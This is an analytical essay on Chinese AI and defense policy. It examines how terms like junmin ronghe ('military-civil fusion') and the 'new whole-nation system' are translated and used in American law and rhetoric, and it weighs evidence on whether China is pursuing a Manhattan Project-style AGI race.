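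## Military-civil fusion or civil-military integration

The PLA cannot build all the AI it wants in its own institutes, so it also draws on universities and companies that mostly serve civilian customers. Under Xi Jinping, this policy has been called 军民融合 (*junmin ronghe*). *Jun* means "military", *min* means "people" or "civilian", and *ronghe* means to blend or merge. Translators have used both "civil-military integration" and "military-civil fusion". The second now appears in American rules on which Chinese researchers may enter the United States and which Chinese shares Americans may own.

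### Combining and fusing

Xi's phrase replaced an older one, 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*), in which *jiehe* means "to combine". Stone (2021), in *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a guide for CASI, found *jiehe* in a 1957 guideline for the arms industry. The term became prominent under Deng Xiaoping, who in 1978 told arms factories to devote at least half their capacity to civilian goods. Some later made well-known motorcycles and televisions. In Deng's time, then, the policy mostly moved resources out of the military.

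Hu Jintao adopted *ronghe* in his report to the 2007 Party Congress. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* counted four uses of the new phrase in the five-year plan that began in 2011 and ten in the next one. Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in March 2015, and in January 2017 he set up a central commission, headed by himself, to run it.

Chinese strategists often use chemistry to explain the difference between *jiehe* and *ronghe*. Stone quotes Xiang Qiao, an executive at China's state-owned aircraft engine maker, who called *jiehe* "a mechanical merger" and *ronghe* "a chemical reaction". *Jiehe* had mainly concerned what arms factories produced, while the broader *ronghe* policy also covered logistics, education, emergency management and new technologies such as AI.

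A third phrase, 军民一体化 (*junmin yitihua*), means roughly "making military and civilian into one body". Chinese scholars often use it to describe American policy, and Xi has used it to describe the final goal of his own policy.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Main period of use | English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*) | combining military and civilian | 1950s; prominent under Deng | "civil-military integration", "military-civil integration" |
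| 军民融合 (*junmin ronghe*) | blending or fusing them | Hu from 2007, Xi from 2012 | "civil-military integration", "military-civil fusion" |
| 军民一体化 (*junmin yitihua*) | making them one | 1990s onward | "civil-military integration" (of the United States), "unified military-civil" |

"Civil-military integration" can therefore stand for any of the three.

### "Integration" in official and American English

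Chinese official translators caused much of the confusion. In *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, published by The Strategy Bridge, Kania pointed out that they often used "civil-military integration" for both *jiehe* and *ronghe*. Xi's commission is usually translated as the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development. The official English version of the 2019 defense white paper uses an even vaguer phrase, "aligning civil and military endeavors".

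Official translators also use "integrated" for *ronghe* where there is nothing to hide, as in 城乡融合发展, which is "integrated urban and rural development" in official English. The use of "integration" for the military-civil policy therefore isn't necessarily an attempt to make it sound harmless.

Some American specialists also translated *junmin ronghe* as "civil-military integration". Lafferty (2019), in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter in a book from the US National Defense University's press, uses the term throughout, even where he prints the Chinese beside it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served the US Congress until 1995, had already used it for American policy and then in a paper on the Chinese and Japanese arms industries. Specialists who kept the term could compare countries without changing vocabulary.

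Kania prefers "fusion" because it is the more literal translation and because the change from *jiehe* to *ronghe* marked a real change of policy. Someone who reads "civil-military integration" in documents from 1985 and 2016 will not know that the Chinese government changed its phrase, or why. She also reports that Chinese scholars now admit "fusion" is accurate. She did not insist on the term in her 2017 article on the AI plan, which gave "military-civil fusion (or civil-military integration)", so she may have come to this view gradually.

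In English, "fusion" sounds finished, but *ronghe* can be a verb as well as a noun, and Chinese officials use it for a process with stages. Official commentary quoted in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Kania and Lorand Laskai, described a transition "from initial fusion to deep fusion". Kania and Laskai found that fusion was still "primarily aspirational" and complained that Americans often discussed it as an accomplished fact. The English word may also make readers think of nuclear fusion, for which Chinese has a different word, 聚变 (*jubian*), though Stone found Chinese strategists who compared *ronghe* to a nuclear reaction as well as a chemical one.

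### American *junmin ronghe*

"Fusion" also makes the policy sound unique to China. But Chinese writers use *junmin ronghe* for American policy too, and many of them think the United States is better at it.

An article from early 2018, which CSET translated, recommends American law as a model. It appeared on a website of China's water ministry, which credited it to the State Council's think tank, the Development Research Center. The article describes a "military-civil fusion legal framework" that begins with the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to raise armies and the president command of them, and continues through dozens of statutes on procurement, patents and small business. CSET's translators used "military-civil fusion" wherever the Chinese had *junmin ronghe*, even where the resulting description of American law would surprise an American defense official.

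The article dates the start of the American strategy to 1994, when the Office of Technology Assessment published *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration*. The office defined integration as merging the defense and commercial industrial bases "into a unified National Technology and Industrial Base". This definition weakens the contrast between the two English terms, because American officials had used the milder word, "integration", for something that could fairly be called fusion.

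Chinese specialists know the 1994 report well. Kania recalled that people in Beijing unexpectedly brought it up when she was there to discuss *junmin ronghe*. In its article, the think tank approved of the report's narrow definition, which covers civilian technology for military use, military technology for civilian use, and technology designed for both. The think tank warned that "an infinitely expanded definition will not be practical", which looks like a criticism of how Chinese officials were using the term.

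Cooperation between the Pentagon and private industry developed over decades, while Chinese leaders are trying to create something similar quickly and by plan. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China that the American system is voluntary and companies can opt out. In China, she said, foreign firms sometimes find their technology in use without their informed consent. These differences are serious, but they concern each government's methods. A reader who knows only the phrase "China's military-civil fusion" may think the aim itself is unusual.

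Translators who choose "fusion" should therefore use it for both countries when the Chinese text uses *ronghe* for both, as CSET did. If they do, "fusion" is the better translation.

### *Junmin ronghe* in the 2017 AI plan

The State Council discussed *junmin ronghe* in two main passages of the 2017 plan. One, listed among the basic principles under the heading 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), calls for military and civilian innovation resources to be "constructed together and shared", in Kania's translation from the article reprinted by 中国经贸聚焦.

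The other passage, one of the plan's six groups of tasks, is entirely about *junmin ronghe* in AI. The State Council wanted regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, along with common technical standards. It wanted AI to strongly support 指挥决策 (command decisions), 军事推演 (war-gaming) and defense equipment. It also wanted civilian uses for military AI.

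This openly states that China intended to use civilian AI research for its armed forces, and the meaning is the same whether the term is translated as "fusion" or "integration". But the verbs are mild. The State Council would 鼓励 ("encourage") strong civilian researchers to take part in defense projects and 促进 ("promote") the exchange of technology in both directions. Neither passage requires a company to hand anything over.

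Local governments then wrote their own versions, as they did for the rest of the plan. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* is a translation of one such version, which cites the 2017 plan as one of the documents it implements. Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, also set up an AI center for military-civil fusion with the Academy of Military Sciences. One of the center's partners is a company that makes underwater robots.

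### Must Chinese companies share their technology?

American leaders described a much more forceful policy. In October 2019, Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China, "whether private, state-owned, or foreign", had to share their technologies with the Chinese military "by law and presidential fiat". Three months later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told an audience in Silicon Valley that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". Peter Thiel, a technology investor, claimed that an amendment to China's constitution required all research done in the country to be shared.

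Thiel's claim depends partly on a translation. The CNAS study traced it to a 2017 amendment to the Communist Party's rules, the 党章 (*dangzhang*), which bind only Party members. China's national constitution is a separate document, the 宪法 (*xianfa*). Official English translations use "constitution" for both, so the two are easy to confuse. Even in the Party document, *junmin ronghe* is only the last of seven listed strategies, after rural revival and sustainable development.

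Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation compulsory. China's legislature put a law to promote *junmin ronghe* on its agenda in 2012, and a draft existed by the fall of 2018. The draft had made little progress by 2020, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back.

Pence and Pompeo were wrong to say that Chinese law already obliged every company to share its technology with the military. China's 2015 National Security Law does give every citizen, company and organization a duty to safeguard national security, and other security laws have similar clauses. Kania and Laskai acknowledged that officials could stretch such clauses to cover military technology, and that the Party could force a company to give up a particular invention without any law. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) also mentions laws that direct commercial shipping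 firms to support the military. It would be fair to say that a Chinese company has no dependable way to refuse such demands.

The policy's record is also hard to reconcile with a general duty to share. Chinese experts estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense-related work in 2010 and about 2 percent in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licenses they needed to take part fully, almost the reverse of what Pence said about foreign firms. Companies could also be uncooperative with civilian regulators. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then delivered it on paper.

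*China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) describes other obstacles. Bitzinger found that attempts at integration from the early 1980s to 2017 had achieved little. Evron thought the new policy had not yet significantly improved military procurement, and Yang argued that the state's secrecy rules kept civilian partners away. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernization but likewise sees weak incentives for private firms and limited success from coercion.

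Newer evidence on AI shows much wider participation. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still led. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were newer kinds of supplier that reported no state ownership, according to a Diplomat article that QOSHE reposted in 2026.

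These figures don't show a jump from 2 percent to 75 percent, because the 2 percent was a share of all private high-tech companies and the three-quarters is a share of the organizations that repeatedly sold AI to the PLA. CSET could also count only the contracts the PLA made public. The notices do show that private companies compete for this work. The same Diplomat article describes 100 Trust, a private company in Taiyuan that has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for using DeepSeek's models. It submitted false bidding documents, presumably because it wanted military contracts, and the military barred it from procurement for a year.

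The PLA can also benefit from companies that never sought its business. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said in August 2025 that it was a civilian company and that third parties had made all military modifications to its machines. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepted this as more or less true, but argued that the Party had brought the military to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. This is a better reason for American concern than the nonexistent law Pence described, because it shows how civilian technology reaches the PLA when nobody is forced to hand it over.

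Tobin and colleagues think the policy has already succeeded. They point to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which began as a military project and now has large commercial uses, and to shipyards that build warships beside merchant vessels for foreign customers. Their examples are strong, although China might have become the world's largest shipbuilder without *junmin ronghe*. They also ask how to regulate technology when a rival "has systematically erased the boundaries" between peaceful and military uses. That description is close to true of shipbuilding, but the evidence shows that only some AI companies, though many, now cross the boundary, and many still do not.

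The difference matters to arguments about both an AI race with China and safety cooperation with it. If every Chinese AI company is in effect part of the PLA, any Chinese commercial advance is a military one, which readily supports the race narrative. Safety cooperation becomes harder to defend, because a technical exchange with a Chinese laboratory would look like help for the Chinese military.

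### The phrase in American law

A May 2020 proclamation by President Donald Trump suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. It applied to those with ties to any Chinese entity that "implements or supports" the "military-civil fusion strategy", which it defined as "actions … to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for China's military.

Kania and Laskai called this definition "largely divorced" from the Chinese policy. The policy does include the use of foreign technology, but the proclamation presented that part as the whole policy. A Tianjin company that wrote its own drone software and sold it to the PLA would be a model of *junmin ronghe*, but the definition would exclude it because no foreign technology was involved. The definition would also cover a spy who stole an engine design for a state arms factory, a kind of theft that states practiced long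 before Hu Jintao adopted the phrase.

The definition also left the rule's reach uncertain, because it depended on which universities officials counted. Tobin and colleagues say the rule covered a "very narrow set" of applicants with known military ties who wanted to collect sensitive knowledge. Tobin helped write the administration's China strategy, so she would know what officials intended. But the wording depends on an applicant's institution, and several hundred Chinese universities have military funding, military students or defense laboratories.

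In November 2020 Trump barred Americans from investing in 31 companies, including the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. His order described military-civil fusion as "compelling civilian Chinese companies to support its military and intelligence activities", repeating the claim that Pence and Pompeo had made. Less than six months earlier, his administration had explained the phrase as taking technology from foreigners.

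Congress took a more practical approach in a defense law passed around the end of that year. Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies, including any "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry. A company can count as a contributor if, for example, it is located in a fusion zone, holds a license for military production or advertises on a military procurement website. A court can check these facts, but the law also lets the Pentagon add other companies it considers appropriate. Asia Times reported that the Pentagon had put Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on the list, which restricts their access to American defense contracts.

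Export controls depend less on the phrase, because they are generally based on whether a product has a military use or buyer. But the policy influenced how officials applied them. In 2018 Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, argued in a speech that fusion made it hard to trust civilian buyers in China. Several months later the Department of Energy refused to license exports of civilian nuclear technology to a Chinese state company. The Biden administration kept the existing restrictions and added controls on advanced chips in 2022, though it mentioned fusion less often.

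### Dropped, renamed or hidden

By then Chinese leaders were speaking about it less too. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 mentioned *junmin ronghe* ten times, but the outline for the next plan didn't mention it, and neither did the outline for 2026 to 2030, issued in March 2026. According to Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, reposted by QOSHE from The Diplomat, the premier's yearly report last included the phrase in 2019, and Xi seems to have stopped using it in public the same year.

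American pressure is the most likely reason the phrase went out of fashion. "We made it radioactive," Tobin told The Wire China. Chinese set phrases usually change when a new leader brings in new ones, but Xi had championed this one himself. American rules had also made the label a liability for companies. The Wire China found that at least 18 listed companies that had received money from a state fund with "military-civil fusion" in its name had altered that name in their shareholder reports, either by deleting the characters or by replacing them with asterisks.

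Martinson collected good evidence that China had not dropped the policy, although the five-year plans alone might suggest that it had. The Party kept *junmin ronghe* in its constitution when it revised it in 2022. Provincial commissions and offices for it still existed in Shandong, Hainan and Fujian, though their survival doesn't prove that they do much. Guangdong announced a separate plan for *junmin ronghe* in an appendix to its plan for 2021 to 2025, but never published it. A joint laboratory in Qingdao, which a PLA Navy admiral leads and which works on undersea warfare, took "military-civil fusion" out of its name but continued its work.

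Martinson concludes that Beijing hid its policy of military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), while others think Beijing mainly renamed and expanded it. The newer phrase is 一体化国家战略体系和能力, which Tobin and colleagues translate as "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Xi used it alongside *junmin ronghe* in his 2017 Congress report, before American criticism became damaging, so the phrase was not invented as a cover in response. A month after that report, Party theorists described such a system as the "end goal" of deep fusion.

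In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) calls the newer policy "a bigger, bolder, and broader undertaking" that includes strategic reserves, supply chains and preparation for national mobilization. A PLA scholar he cites says the commission Xi set up for *junmin ronghe* is in charge of this policy, but Cheung admits that very little is public about how it works. The Pentagon takes a similar view of the name change. According to Task & Purpose, it wrote in its December 2025 report on the Chinese military that Chinese leaders have made fusion part of the broader concept.

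The new phrase begins with 一体化 (*yitihua*), the word Chinese scholars had long used for American "civil-military integration". English readers who had learned to distinguish Chinese "fusion" from "integration" now have to look for "integrated" instead. The official English translation in Xi's 2017 and 2022 Congress reports is even harder to recognize. It reads "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which omits 体系 ("system") and sounds like a general statement about good planning.

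Descriptions of military-civil fusion as "hidden" and as "renamed" are both partly right. Companies and laboratories concealed their connection to *junmin ronghe*, and at least one province kept its plan for it secret. But the leadership kept announcing the larger goal under another name, in the 2022 Congress report and in the Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan. War on the Rocks discussed those proposals as a continuation of fusion.

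Martinson concludes more broadly that authoritative Chinese documents have "limited utility" for understanding Beijing's intentions, because officials can remove whatever embarrasses them. His warning about missing words is sound, and it also applies to anyone who cites the absence of *junmin ronghe* from the last two five-year plans as a sign of restraint. But his judgment of the documents goes too far, since the Party's constitution still contained the old phrase and Xi's reports contained its successor. An analyst who searched only for *junmin ronghe* would have missed the successor.

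## The "new whole-nation system" and the Manhattan Project comparison

Military-civil fusion is one of several ways Chinese leaders direct the country's resources toward chosen technologies. They call the general method 新型举国体制 (*xinxing juguo tizhi*). *Xinxing* means "new-type", *juguo* "the whole country" and *tizhi* a system or set of institutions, so a close translation is "new whole-nation system". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, to use this system for AI. Five months earlier, an American commission had urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI. Reading the two statements together can make it look as if both governments are entering the same race.

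### Medals, bombs and markets

Many Chinese people associate *juguo tizhi*, or "whole-nation system", with sport. The state picks out promising children, trains them in its sports schools and concentrates money on events in which China can win Olympic medals. Chinese writers also apply the phrase to 两弹一星, "two bombs, one satellite", the programs that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. A special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and institutes across the country to supply what the weapon designers needed. The American comparison to the Manhattan Project is therefore close to one of the phrase's associations in China.

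The word "new" marks a difference from those programs. Unlike a bomb, a chip has to be cheap enough to sell by the million, and state orders are a poor way to achieve that. In 2019 the Party's Central Committee used a longer version of the phrase, which places the system "under the conditions of the socialist market economy" and gives its purpose as breakthroughs in key core technologies. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session that the government supplies organization and money but accepts that the market is what can effectively deliver breakthroughs.

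China's State Council listed some of the methods in the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Under 揭榜挂帅 (*jiebang guashuai*), officials publish a technical problem and put whoever has the best answer in charge of solving it. Under 赛马 (*saima*, "horse racing"), several teams compete on the same problem. Officials may pay through prizes or after the work is done. Zhou's committee would have been familiar with one method, a special mechanism for transferring skilled people to major tasks (重大任务人才特殊调配机制).

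Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that companies leading state-funded projects are also to have more say over technical routes, partners and spending. He thought Chinese leaders were worried that too many discoveries happen in state universities and institutes, where people have little reason to turn them into products. In the same forum, Charles Sun of Yale described how subsidies steer AI companies without direct orders. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price preference for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips.

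### One sentence, seven translations

Xinhua published the fullest public account of Xi's April 2025 remarks. CSET translated it as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and CSIS made another translation. Xinhua's own English version is *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Cao's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025), in China Daily, and Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) also include English versions of the same sentence, as does ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

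| Source | Rendering of 新型举国体制 |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, official English | "the new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" |
| Cao | "the country's system for mobilizing resources nationwide" |
| Xinhua, translated by CSET | "the new structure for leveraging national capabilities" |
| CSIS | "the new national system" |
| Reuters | "new whole national system" |
| Loke, in DigiChina | the new "whole-of-nation" approach |
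| ChinaTalk | "whole of nation" system |

The official wording predates the session. The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature used almost the same words in its English version of the Third Plenum decision, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), where 健全新型举国体制 becomes "improve the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide". The Chinese has no direct equivalent of "mobilizing" or "resources", because the translators explained the phrase instead of translating it word for word. Their version is more informative than "whole-nation system", which is vague to readers who don't know about Chinese sports schools. It also doesn't hide much, since English speakers associate "mobilizing" with war.

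"New national system" is the weakest of the seven because it loses the idea of a combined effort. Cao and ChinaTalk leave out "new", the only word in the phrase that shows the government no longer intends to work as it did in the 1960s. DigiChina's editor mentions another version, "new whole state system", from an academic article. *Guo* (国) can mean "country" or "state", but "state" suggests government agencies alone, and the change since Zhou's time is mostly in the role of companies.

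A more doubtful choice comes later in CSET's translation, where Xi says what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI". The Chinese is 赢得优势. *Youshi* (优势) is the ordinary word for an advantage, and CSET translated it as "advantages" a few paragraphs earlier, when Xi applied it to the whole-nation system. China Daily's subheading has "secure competitive edge". "Superiority" is a dictionary meaning, but it brings to mind air superiority, and CSET repeated it in the summary at the top, which many people will read instead of the full text. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s Xi Calls for Self-Sufficiency in AI Development amid US Rivalry* went further and described China as a country that "vies with the US for supremacy".

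Jamestown Foundation's *A Five Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* uses an even stronger phrase, saying the session elevated AI as "a decisive technology for national power". No such phrase appears in CSET's translation of Xinhua's report. The closest wording is Xi's description of AI as "a strategic technology" that is leading a new round of scientific and industrial change.

### What the system is for

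The State Council's 2017 plan on AI already contained a related phrase. George Washington University's *China AI Strategy*, a summary of the plan, lists among its principles the use of the socialist system to "concentrate resources". The Chinese is 集中力量办大事, "concentrate forces to do big things", a slogan that Chinese officials often use to explain how China built the bomb. The phrase "whole-nation system" itself appears in four later documents.

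| Document | Purpose of the whole-nation system | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Improving the national innovation system | In another chapter, as one of eight strategic industries |
| Xi's Politburo remarks, April 2025 | Developing AI | The subject of the session; AGI not mentioned |
| Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other named fields | Mostly in a later section, on digital technology |
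| Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | More original results in science and technology | One of several frontier fields in the same chapter; 通用人工智能 comes four chapters later |

In the Third Plenum decision, the Central Committee connected the new whole-nation system with education, science and the training of skilled people. It discussed AI in a separate chapter.

Xi's remarks are the best official support for describing a whole-nation effort on AI, because he mentioned the system in his opening sentence on the subject. According to Xinhua, he then called for China to "concentrate our efforts" on core technologies such as high-end chips and foundational software, which other programs run on. Chips were the most urgent shortage because American export controls had made advanced ones hard for Chinese companies to buy. The rest of his remarks covered industrial applications, data,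 government purchasing, schools and AI's risks.

Six months later, the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) tied the system to six fields: integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end equipment, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It also called for 超常规措施 in these fields. The official English translation is "unconventional measures", but many foreign writers use "extraordinary measures". IGCC, a University of California research institute, reported the list correctly and read it as a drive for self-sufficiency in those fields.

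MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) wrongly applied the "extraordinary measures" to China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. In the outline that China's legislature passed in March 2026, AI and quantum technology come in the section after those measures, under a separate "strategic deployment". The mistake is understandable, because the whole-nation system appears at the start of the chapter and covers both sections, and because better chips would help Chinese AI. But a government that takes emergency measures to replace imported chips is responding to a shortage, and would have reason to do so even if nobody had thought of AGI.

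### "Exploring paths" to 通用人工智能

The State Council's outline for 2026 to 2030 mentions 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The term appears in the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore paths for developing" it), at the end of a sentence that encourages work on AI agents, robots and other techniques. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* finds AGI in the State Council's 2017 plan, which included mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics.

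The Chinese term is the same in both plans, so these two claims are inconsistent. If 通用人工智能 always means AGI, the State Council mentioned it nine years before Trivium's date, and if it only means general-purpose AI, neither plan mentions AGI. Commenters on the web forum LessWrong had much the same argument under the heading *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One objected that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. Another answered that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document because its priorities usually affect which officials win promotion.

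Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, also prefers "general-purpose AI". She argued in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the Chinese term describes a tool's range of uses, while American definitions of AGI are usually based on human-like intelligence. The outline's next sentence partly supports her. There the State Council contrasts 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", with models for particular industries, and *tongyong* (通用) plainly means "general-purpose". But the same sentence also counts against her, because in it the State Council wanted more general-purpose models, which China already had in 2026. It would hardly have called for *exploring* paths toward something that Chinese companies were already selling. The drafters probably had something like AGI in mind, though perhaps not the superhuman machine that some Americans mean by the term.

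Either way, the verb is weak. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. Costigan adds that the premier's work report for 2026, which sets tasks for a single year, didn't mention AGI. Elsewhere in the outline, the State Council used much stronger language, saying it wants China to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications". The official English of the October recommendations states the corresponding aim more calmly, as to "gain the edge in AI industrial application". An English reader could easily miss how competitive the Chinese is, but the competition is over using AI in industry.

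### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains. It wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

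One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told reporters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the report and concluded that it didn't support the claim. The report described Chinese state support for AI and the PLA's interest in it, but did not show that Chinese leaders were trying to build a machine that equals people at every task. A government can subsidize an industry and buy its products for the army without having that goal.

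Lovely's criticism is persuasive. The Commission could have cited some Chinese texts, but they are weak evidence of a crash program. The Politburo briefly mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023, and Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the same year, but neither described such a program. The four documents on the whole-nation system don't either, since none of them directs the system at AGI, and three of them appeared after the Commission's report.

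The recommendation did not come from a mistranslation. The Commission's claim about Chinese intentions rested on very little Chinese text, and "Manhattan Project" was an American comparison for an American program. But the comparison gave readers a ready-made way to interpret "whole-nation system" when that phrase appeared in the news five months later.

American leaders began the original Manhattan Project partly because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Allied investigators learned toward the end of the war that Germany had not come close to building one. The decision may still have been right, because nobody could safely assume that the Germans would fail. An advocate of an American AGI program could make the same defense today, but it would rest on uncertainty about China, which is a weaker argument than the claim that China is already racing.

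Eric Schmidt, who told Americans in 2017 that China meant to "dominate the industries of AI", opposed the idea on other grounds. In March 2025, he and two co-authors argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI would alarm China and might provoke it to sabotage the work. Their argument doesn't depend on whether China has a similar project.

### Wuhan and the case for a Chinese AGI drive

After the Commission's report, other researchers offered much better evidence from Chinese sources. In the CSET study *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) described AGI as a goal that Chinese companies, institutes and the national government share. They examined Wuhan, an inland city where two state-funded groups work on AI in the same development zone.

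The first group includes the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei. In May 2021 they and the zone announced the 武汉通用人工智能平台 (Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform) to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. They also developed Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images.

The second group works at an institute that Peking University helped set up in November 2022. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu thinks a system must act in a real or simulated environment to become truly intelligent, and that training on more text won't be enough. His colleagues have built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of artificial people.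 City officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements, while the AI learns from what happens. Hannas and colleagues expect successful methods to spread from Wuhan to the rest of China.

This is strong evidence that state money supports scientists who want to build AGI. Zhu uses "AGI" to mean much more than a versatile chatbot, and the institutes belong to the two largest state-funded groups in the field. The evidence also counters the view that China isn't pursuing AGI because it lacks the chips to copy the American method.

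The study is less convincing about a national goal. Hannas and colleagues translate 通用人工智能 as "AGI" in one phrase from the 2021 announcement and as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of the platform, although both come from the same project. If the platform's immediate purpose was to supply AI to local companies, "general-purpose AI" would fit at least as well. They also quote a January 2025 funding guide from China's main science foundation as confirmation that the state backs the social simulator. The passage calls for realistic simulations of many interacting AI agents, which closely matches Zhu's work, but it doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulator.

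The scale also falls short of a Manhattan Project. One of the institutes planned to employ 200 researchers. Wuhan's AI computing center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly the output of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, when the American company xAI was running a cluster of about 100,000. Forecasts for all of Wuhan's computing networks in 2025 were 75 times higher, but hospitals, factories and gene-sequencing firms share that capacity. Zhu would reply that his approach needs less computing power, and if he is right, the comparison with American clusters means little.

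The state has also moved closer to the companies. In 2025 Loke saw no sign that the Chinese government was "placing key resources behind handpicked AGI champions". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote this part of the account, added that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its value rests partly on expected state support. Central and local governments were also seeking shares in other AI start-ups.

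These stakes give officials more influence over laboratories that want to build AGI, and they are the best evidence that Loke's judgment may be out of date. They don't show how officials want to use that influence. Graylin reports that local leaders answer for jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and a share in a promising company would help with all of these. Some companies resist state investment because it could hurt their business abroad.

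The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing is "fusing" the pursuit of AGI and the spread of AI through the economy in one state-directed project, rather than choosing between them. This interpretation would fit much of this evidence. The outline for 2026 to 2030 is compatible with it, since the State Council promoted applications and also wanted officials to assess whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But the interpretation is hard to test, because if every factory that adopts AI counts as a step toward AGI, almost no Chinese policy could count as evidence against it.

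### One goal among several

Chinese companies' statements to visitors in Shanghai in July 2026 are hard to reconcile with a national race to AGI. According to Graylin and colleagues, the laboratories define AGI practically, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The Americans most worried about China tend to think that whoever reaches AGI first will keep a permanent lead. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very capable worker has less reason to believe that a few months' delay would be fatal.

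The computers these companies use also weaken the comparison. Graylin found that the companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, through partners outside China, because Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. The Manhattan Project did not rely on rented plants abroad to enrich its uranium. A secret Chinese program could exist, as the Chinese bomb program once did, and official silence doesn't rule it out. But it would need a very large number of advanced chips, which are what Xi said China most needed to learn to make.

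Most analysts of the 2026–2030 plan found the same emphasis on applications. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing was prioritizing broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier, although it still advised American and European officials to treat the plan as a warning. Loke similarly thought in 2025 that Chinese leaders believed they could win the competition with the United States through adoption, without a race to AGI.

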